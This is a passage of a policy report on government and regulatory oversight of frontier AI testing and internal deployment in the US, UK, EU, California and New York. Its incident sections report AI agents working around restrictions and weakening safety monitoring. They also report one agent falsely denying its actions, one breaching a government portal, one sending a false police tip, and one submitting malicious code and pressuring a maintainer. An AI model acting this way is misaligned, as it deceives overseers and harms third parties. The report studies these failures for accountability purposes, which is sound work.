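Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted being shut down, would not meet it on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of a shift from making AI safe to making it secure against attackers.

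The NSA's director makes the "determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, other defence officials, but does not need their agreement. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the benchmark and the voluntary arrangement. They consult the Commerce Department through its standards agency, NIST, which houses the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The director does not have to consult NIST about the determination.

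Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find some risks and that major developers may decline to take part.

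The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that a company can refuse access but can't refuse or contest the "covered" label. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so his objection matters mainly if officials use the label to put pressure on a company. Officials also have other ways to do that, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

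### The framework completed in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials presented it the next day to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The final copy had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

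An earlier *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios on 4 August, describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, few employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

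The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mitchell reported that officials were considering adding them. They have good reason to, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. The NSA is therefore more likely to test what customers will get, but by then a company may have been using the model internally for months.

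The administration has not said which companies are taking part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and an official told Axios that talks involved "many more" companies, but this does not show that any of them has submitted a model. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that he named no companies and noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside government or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

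Pressure to publish the framework grew in the following weeks. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy helps the large companies that have read it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

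The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the White House could show the framework to foreign reviewers without declassifying anything. So far it has left even allies guessing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Reports that officials have held models back

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models or say what legal power officials used, and the companies may simply have agreed to wait.

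If the report is right, US officials may in practice be deciding which models are released. A reviewer who read only the order would miss this and conclude that the United States has a voluntary programme with no power to block a release.

VandeHei also described a case that officials kept secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether they all did. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said there was no immediate threat. Reviewers visiting in October would probably have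 heard nothing about this, although it was among the most important issues facing the American testers.

The NSA also has its own uses for the models it tests. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that spies on foreign networks may want a model with strong hacking abilities to stay available, at least to itself. This doesn't mean its tests are biased, but a reviewer would want to know whether the people who judge a model's risks answer to the people who want to use it.

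### What the civilian centre still does

*Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already competing to test models before the order. The civilian centre had a head start, and in May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers,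 citing the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The centre survived and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones. The centre also works with the intelligence agencies on test methods. Its recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the order, so the pause on publishing either ended or did not cover every model.

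The centre still publishes methods. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. Foreign reviewers could learn a good deal from the centre, but it may not be keen to host them, because its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

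### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain gives the public role in testing to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise security. It works with the defence ministry's research laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. At the end of 2025 the institute had no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depended on companies' cooperation, as the American testers officially do.

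The institute has published results in ways that protect both companies and test content. In May 2024 it reported the performance of five models, identified only by colours. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British testers gave Anthropic's model both public and private hacking challenges, and reported success rates without publishing the private challenges. The institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so outsiders can check how it works and use it themselves.

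These reports cover only what the institute chooses to publish. It needs companies to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. If it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never tested. Outsiders also can't tell whether GCHQ runs its own tests.

### What a foreign reviewer could check

| What to check | United States | Britain |
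|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The order is public and the framework could be shown; the authority for holding models back is unclear | Ministers' policy and voluntary agreements, with no testing law at the end of 2025 |
| Staffing | Open at the civilian centre; mostly secret at the NSA | Reviewers could interview the institute's staff; GCHQ's share of the work is harder to see |
| Methods | NIST publishes guides; the NSA's benchmark is classified | Inspect and some methods are public; the most sensitive tests are private |
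| Thresholds | Classified | The institute publishes capability levels for some tests, but has no official threshold for release |
| Results | The civilian centre publishes some; the NSA's are secret | Published for some models |
| Follow-up | Press reports of delays, with no official account | Companies sometimes describe what they fixed; the institute can't force them to |

Developers can disclose how they responded to test findings even when the tests are secret. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. A reviewer could ask for more such examples and check how long each fix took.

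### The case for secrecy and the case for evidence

Some secrecy is necessary. A realistic hacking test may include unpatched flaws in real software, so publishing it would help criminals. The choice of tasks could also reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous or hardest to stop. If developers had the tasks, their models might learn the answers in training, which would make the scores unreliable.

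Publishing the threshold would make it easier to evade. Suppose a model must be reviewed if it solves at least 60 of 100 tasks. A developer who knew this could tune a model to solve 59, avoid the review, and restore its full ability later. But keeping the threshold secret makes it easier for officials to change it for a company they dislike.

Model secrets also need protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold them, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the companies' encryption research. But neither risk justifies hiding how many models were tested or the procedure for settling disagreements.

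The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that the public should not have to accept decisions about frontier models on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since there are currently none.

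This would catch more technical errors without revealing anything to attackers. It would do less to convince a foreign government, because the Defense Department would be paying for the assessment of its own agency. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants a bigger change. She is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

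#### What testers could show without revealing the tests

The NSA already works under a partly public procedure for another sensitive decision. When American agencies find an unknown software flaw, they decide together whether to tell the maker or keep it for spying. The government published the rules for this in 2017, including which agencies take part and what they must weigh, while keeping most individual decisions secret. It could do the same for model testing, and reviewers could then ask for several kinds of evidence:

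- **Totals.** How many models companies submitted, how many reached the threshold and how many releases officials delayed. With so few frontier developers, annual figures might identify a company, so the totals may have to cover several years.
- **Dates.** When testers received each model and when they sent their findings, which would show whether 30 days is long enough.
- **Blind checks.** Someone outside the testing team could slip in a model whose abilities are already known and see whether the testers measure them correctly. Forensic laboratories use similar exercises.
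- **Old tests.** Officials could release tasks once software makers have fixed the flaws in them.
- **Proof that the threshold stayed the same.** Officials could combine the threshold with a long random code and publish a digital fingerprint of the result. An auditor who later saw both could confirm that nobody had changed the threshold, while the fingerprint alone would reveal nothing useful.

This evidence could show that testers are competent and treat companies consistently. But a benchmark can be consistent and still too easy, or measure skills that matter little in a real attack. To check for these flaws, reviewers would have to read the current tasks, which would require security clearance.

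## AI models used inside the companies that build them

A company's use of its own AI models is not a state secret, and laws in the European Union, California and New York already cover some of it. Regulators still know little about it, because a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company sees what it does.

### How internal use differs from a public product

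An AI company may have an internal assistant that drafts contracts for its lawyers or an agent that designs experiments for its researchers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most capable systems internally first, and think companies may keep some of them in-house permanently. They wrote their report, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, for Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

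Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and usage limits. Staff may instead use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies accept the extra risk because they control the environment and the users are employees. This reasoning is sound for misuse by staff, since an employer can log what its engineers do and dismiss them, but these controls protect much less against a model that does something nobody asked for.

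Internal systems also have wider access than public chatbots, which can't run code on their developers' servers. An internal research agent may be able to read the company's code, write some of it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. If an engineer asks such an agent to speed up a training run, it might do so by dropping a slow quality check on the data. Every later run that uses the same code would inherit the change, including runs for models that the public will use.

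Companies release public products in versions, partly because customers complain when an update breaks something they have built, but staff can change an internal system whenever they like. They may train it further on company code, give it another tool, and run several variants side by side. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's description of how Claude Opus 4.6 came into use. During late training, the company gave staff several snapshots of the model for provisional use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", so it would be hard to say exactly when deployment began.

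Customers, journalists, academics and competitors find faults in a public model whether or not its developer wants them to. Employees also find faults in internal models, and often understand them better than outsiders would, but they report what they find to their employer.

Stix and colleagues worry most about internal models that do AI research. In one scenario, a "scheming" system, which secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, helps to build its successors and could gain access and resources before anyone noticed. In another, a company automates its research so successfully that it gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Neither of these forecast scenarios has happened.

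Companies already use AI models to build new ones. Pistillo cites AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A regulator that waits for a product's release is therefore examining something that earlier models helped to build, and it may never have heard of those models.

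### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws take their assumptions from product safety, where a company develops a product, then sells it, and the danger begins with the sale. They find that this leaves three gaps in how the laws cover internal models: unclear scope, assessments made at one point in time, and missing information.

A law that attaches duties to models a company "deploys" or "places on the market" may not cover a model that never leaves the company. Exemptions for research add to the uncertainty, because a model that helps to design its successor is both an object of research and a working tool. A narrow definition of research would burden ordinary experiments, but a broad one would let a company describe almost anything as research.

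Fixed assessments are a problem because internal systems keep changing between them. A company might reassess a model only after a change it considers material, with the threshold set at a 10% improvement on some measure of ability. Twelve weekly updates of 2% each would all fall below the threshold, but together would make the model about 27% better on that measure (1.02<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.27). A quarterly report would eventually catch this, but only if the company measured the total change.

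To show that a law covers a developer's internal model, a regulator may need to know how much computing went into it, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. These powers are unusually strong, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could ignore the bill's requirements for years without anyone detecting it, unless an employee spoke up.

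Some regulators in other industries get information much earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit detailed plans to regulators before they run trials. These examples suggest that trade secrets don't make early oversight impossible, although nuclear and drug regulators had decades to build the necessary staff and procedures.

A law with unclear scope can in effect exclude models used inside the companies that build them, while fixed assessments and missing information limit what regulators can see of those models. Kwon and Casper compared the January 2026 versions of the legal texts, which regulators had hardly begun to apply. Their paper is therefore good evidence of what officials can demand, but only weak evidence of what they have learned in practice.

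### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models

The AI Act doesn't state clearly whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo thinks it usually does, and his main argument has four steps:

1. A company connects its model to tools, data and permissions so that staff can use it. The result is an "AI system" under the Act.
2. The Act applies to providers who put systems "into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin seems to do exactly that.
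3. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, including the testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk.

The third step is necessary because the Act covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but covers models only once the company has placed them on the market. Without Recital 97, the Act might cover an internal tool built on a small, specialised model but not one built on a frontier model, which would be strange for a law concerned with systemic risk.

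The same recital contains the best argument against Pistillo's reading. It says the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The dispute therefore depends largely on what "essential" means.

Much like the recital, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. This is easy to judge in some cases. For example, Elon Musk has said that Grok will read every post on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what users see, and that use is plainly part of a service.

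A model that writes much of the code for its developer's next chatbot probably qualifies too, though the company could argue that human engineers could have done the work. A model used to explore research ideas not tied to a particular product is a much harder case, and it may be the company's most capable model. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

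#### The exemption for scientific research

Companies could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the word "sole" excludes a general-purpose agent that also does commercial work and because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

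He explains the difference using the EU's law on chemicals. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a manufacturing process. By analogy, researchers who train a model to misbehave in order to study it in a controlled setting are doing scientific research, while engineers who use an agent to speed up the training of a commercial model are doing product research. The comparison makes sense, but AI research has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and a court need not accept the analogy.

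The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends when internal deployment begins, because the system is then in service. It is hard to say when internal deployment of Opus 4.6 began, because its move from testing to daily use was gradual.

Pistillo's reading is convincing for an agent that staff in Europe use to build commercial products. It is less convincing for an American company that restricts its most capable agents to its American offices, because nobody has settled what "in the Union" requires. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, which might include code or research results that the company sends to its European staff. But the regulator would have to know where the code came from to apply that rule.

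### What the EU's regulator would receive

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. The notice could arrive well before release, so the AI Office may know more about models in development than Kwon and Casper's account suggests. But a developer that never intends to release the model in Europe may think it does not have to notify the Commission.

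The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, adds further duties. Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how they manage risk. When they place a model on the market, they must also send the Office a Model Report with test results and an account of how the model has been used, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. They must update that report when the model's capabilities change materially, but they judge for themselves whether a change is material.

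Kwon and Casper say that for models used only internally, the AI Office gets mainly the framework and reports of serious incidents, because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. But they also accept that most internal models count as placed on the market once they are part of a working system. If that is right, developers owe Model Reports for those models too. To find out how the AI Office reads the law, a peer reviewer could ask whether it has ever received a Model Report for an unreleased model.

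The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A model that the company plans to sell in Europe therefore gets some scrutiny while staff are using it, but a model kept for internal use gets less.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to people's health, rights or property, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the code, developers should also use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already judged safe or they can't find qualified experts. The AI Office can request technical documents, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

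### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the transparency reports that developers must publish don't cover models used only internally. But it has separate rules on internal use for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

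These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the text in the legal database AGORA lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

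#### The meaning of "extensively"

A developer must also describe in its framework how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same words, defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use, the amount of computing or how much the company depends on the results. By headcount, a thousand employees asking a model to tidy their emails is more extensive use than one small team letting an agent run experiments around the clock, but the agent may have much more influence over the company's next model.

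Kwon and Casper treat this as the main ambiguity in both laws. It lets a company put off the review indefinitely by never considering its use extensive. The ambiguity matters less for the summaries, because companies must send them for any assessment of internal use, extensive or not. But a company with no new assessment has nothing to summarise. A company must follow its own published framework, so a regulator could object if the framework promised regular assessments and none arrived, but the company decides what the framework promises.

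#### What officials can do with the summaries

California's office gets summaries without the underlying test results or logs, and SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand more or to test a model itself. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to submit the summaries.

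Amendments listed in a California Legislature analysis weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The final protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who comes across misconduct by an AI agent may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

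The office must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets it pass incident reports to the federal government and other authorities, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Foreign peer reviewers could probably ask how many summaries arrived, who read them and whether anyone asked a follow-up question, but they would be much less likely to read one themselves.

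It may also be hard to tell which models SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later tuning. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three well-known models exceeded that threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Newer models have probably exceeded it since. Outsiders have almost no basis for estimating the computing used to train a model that has never been released, and the regulator depends on the developer to calculate it.

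#### New York's additions

New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Most of the act's rules on internal use match California's, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes several useful changes.

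Large developers must report every three months unless the new office agrees to a different schedule. They must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state and renew the registration every two years. The office will publish a list of registered developers. The list will show which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about, because companies do not register individual models.

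The New York office can also pass the internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", though the bill doesn't make clear whether that includes foreign ones. More importantly, it can write rules and require further reports, so it could ask for more detail on internal models, and perhaps define "extensively", without new legislation. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. Their absence matters more for internal models than for public ones, because employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

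| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Placing a model on the market, which may include internal use; knowing that training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; a decision to use a model "extensively" | The same, plus developing or operating a frontier model in the state |
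| What the regulator receives | Notice of the model, a general safety framework, incident reports and possibly a Model Report | Confidential summaries and reports of critical incidents | The same, plus the developer's registration |
| How often | At notification and after material changes; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Every three months or on a schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days of discovery | Every three months or on a schedule the office accepts; incidents within 72 hours |
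| Who verifies it | The AI Office can request documents; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Nobody routinely, though the office can write further rules |

### Pre-emption and enforcement

Federal law could override both state laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a light national framework. A CSIS comparison running to June 2026 found no federal framework in place. Under SB 53's own terms, federal law prevails, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Pentagon contract that restricted what a supplier could disclose might therefore limit what California learned about that supplier's internal models.

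American states differ on whether to require independent evaluation. Drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but legislators removed it from both. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved. A peer reviewer who visited only California and New York could wrongly conclude that no American state was willing to require it.

No penalty over internal deployment appears to have become public in Europe or California. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because European fines became possible only in August and California's officials depend mostly on what developers tell them. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised annual reports on critical incidents and whistleblower complaints, but it does not have to publish even a count of the internal-use summaries.

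### Incidents that developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. It had no satisfying explanation for them.

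Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

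In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along, but a strange message on a public tip line gives little reason to suspect an AI developer.

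| Incident | Setting | What the sorting depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two October cases | Probably internal use | The monitoring was OpenAI's own |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Testing and internal use | Anthropic's report covers both |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Testing or internal use, with a released model | Anthropic's report concerns its own use of Claude, and customers could already use Haiku 4.5 |
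| Breach of the Medicare portal | Unclear | The facts above don't settle whether staff, testers or a customer were using the agent |

None of these is clearly a case of a released product failing while a customer was using it. The Philadelphia case also shows that a model's label may not match the setting in which it is used. A regulator could have had a complete file on the public version of Haiku 4.5 and still known nothing about what it was doing inside Anthropic.

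State law would have required developers to report few of these incidents, if any. SB 53 and RAISE define a critical safety incident in the same way, and most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A false tip that the police treat as spam doesn't qualify, and neither does a data portal breach with minor effects. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's October cases might fit, because one of the agents falsely denied what it had done, but OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" persistence. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher, and if it decides that it wasn't, the regulator may never hear of the case.

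The deadlines would not have helped with the late discovery either. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it determines that one has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore has longer to report an incident than one that monitors them well. If the false tip had been reportable, Anthropic could have taken two months to notice it and still met either deadline.

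The published cases come from companies that looked for misconduct and chose to describe it. OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that has published none, since the other company may not have looked. Outsiders also can't calculate a rate of misconduct, because there is no public figure for how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The disclosures do show that agents used inside a developer can affect people who have never dealt with the company. A peer reviewer could ask the regulator when its staff first heard of each published case. If they learned of it from the newspapers, the visibility gap is real, regardless of any reporting requirements in the statute.

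### A test that went wrong inside a public body

Britain's AI Security Institute had a serious incident of its own in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

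*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

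The institute that ran this test is part of a government department, unlike the testers in the American cases, so peer reviewers could ask who approved the internet connection, whether anyone was watching the model at the time and how soon staff contacted the maintainer. They could also compare the institute's rules from before July with the current ones. Some of the material would be sensitive, but the main questions concern ordinary laboratory practice and can be answered without seeing the model's weights.

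A state could still keep reviewers away from the institute by limiting the review to regulators, since the institute has no power to regulate, but that limit would be hard to defend after an incident like this one. Reviewers would have no right to question Anthropic. Both organisations had given a model live internet access during tests, and Anthropic says it has suspended that access for its internal evaluations. If the institute said the same, reviewers could check by talking to its testers and reading its records. For Anthropic's statement, they would have to rely on the company's word or on whatever a regulator had confirmed.

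## How much of the risk a review would miss

There is no accepted measure of how much frontier AI risk lies in defence agencies or inside developers. The outcomes people fear most from frontier models, such as an engineered epidemic, have not happened, so no one can calculate their rate the way aviation regulators count accidents per million flights. Basic facts about the models have also become scarcer. Stanford HAI, a university institute, found in its yearly AI index (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

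A rough estimate is still useful if readers can see every input, because anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and recalculate.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The estimate divides frontier AI risk by where the harm would begin: in a released product, in internal deployment, or in defence and intelligence work. Risk here means expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by how bad it would be. Each source of risk needs three numbers between 0 and 1:

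- **w** is the source's share of total risk. The shares of all the sources add up to 1.
- **s** is the part of that risk that falls within the regulator's authority.
- **v** is the part of the risk within its authority that the regulator can see.

A review can reach a risk if the regulator has authority over it and can see it, because reviewers can then judge what the regulator did about it. The reachable share of all risk is the sum of w × s × v over the sources.

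The remainder consists of two kinds of gap, which can be calculated from the same numbers. Legal exclusion is the sum of w × (1 − s), and the visibility gap is the sum of w × s × (1 − v).

| Source of risk | w | s | v | Reachable | Legally excluded | Within authority but unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released products | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 38.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Internal deployment | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7.4% | 10.5% | 17.2% |
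| Defence and intelligence | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.4% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| All sources (rounded) | 1.00 | | | 46% | 27% | 27% |

Internal deployment, for example, accounts for 35% of the total risk. The regulator has authority over 70% of that share, or 24.5% of the total. It sees only 30% of what it has authority over, or about 7% of the total.

With these inputs, a review covers about 46% of the risk and misses about 54%. Legal exclusions account for only half of what it misses, or 27% of the total risk, so a critic who counted only the statutory exemptions would overlook an equally large gap.

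All these inputs are invented, though they roughly follow the pattern of existing laws. Regulators have authority over nearly all public products and can try them out like any customer. Their authority over internal use is patchier, and they mostly receive summaries. They have almost no authority over defence. The 0.05 allows for odd cases, such as the duties a company may have under the EU's AI Act for a model it tunes for a ministry.

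Someone who thinks military AI is a bigger danger might choose weights of 0.40 for released products, 0.20 for internal deployment and 0.40 for defence and intelligence. If s and v stay the same, the share of the risk that a review can reach falls to about 36%. The review would miss the other 64%, of which about 46 percentage points are legally excluded and 18 are unseen.

### What moves the result

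Multiplying s by v gives the fraction of the risk from each source that a review can reach: 76% for released products, 21% for internal deployment and 2.5% for defence and intelligence. The total therefore depends mostly on how much of the risk comes from released products. If that share is between 30% and 70%, and the other two sources split the rest evenly, a review would reach between 31% and 57% of the total risk. The maximum is 76%, which would require all the risk to come from released products.

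Disagreement about whether armies or AI companies are more dangerous has much less effect on the total share of risk a review would miss. Moving ten points of risk from internal deployment to defence lowers the share a review can reach by less than two points. However, the share missed because of legal exclusion rises by 6.5 points, while the share missed because of limited visibility falls by almost 5. Two people could therefore agree on how much a review misses and still want quite different reforms.

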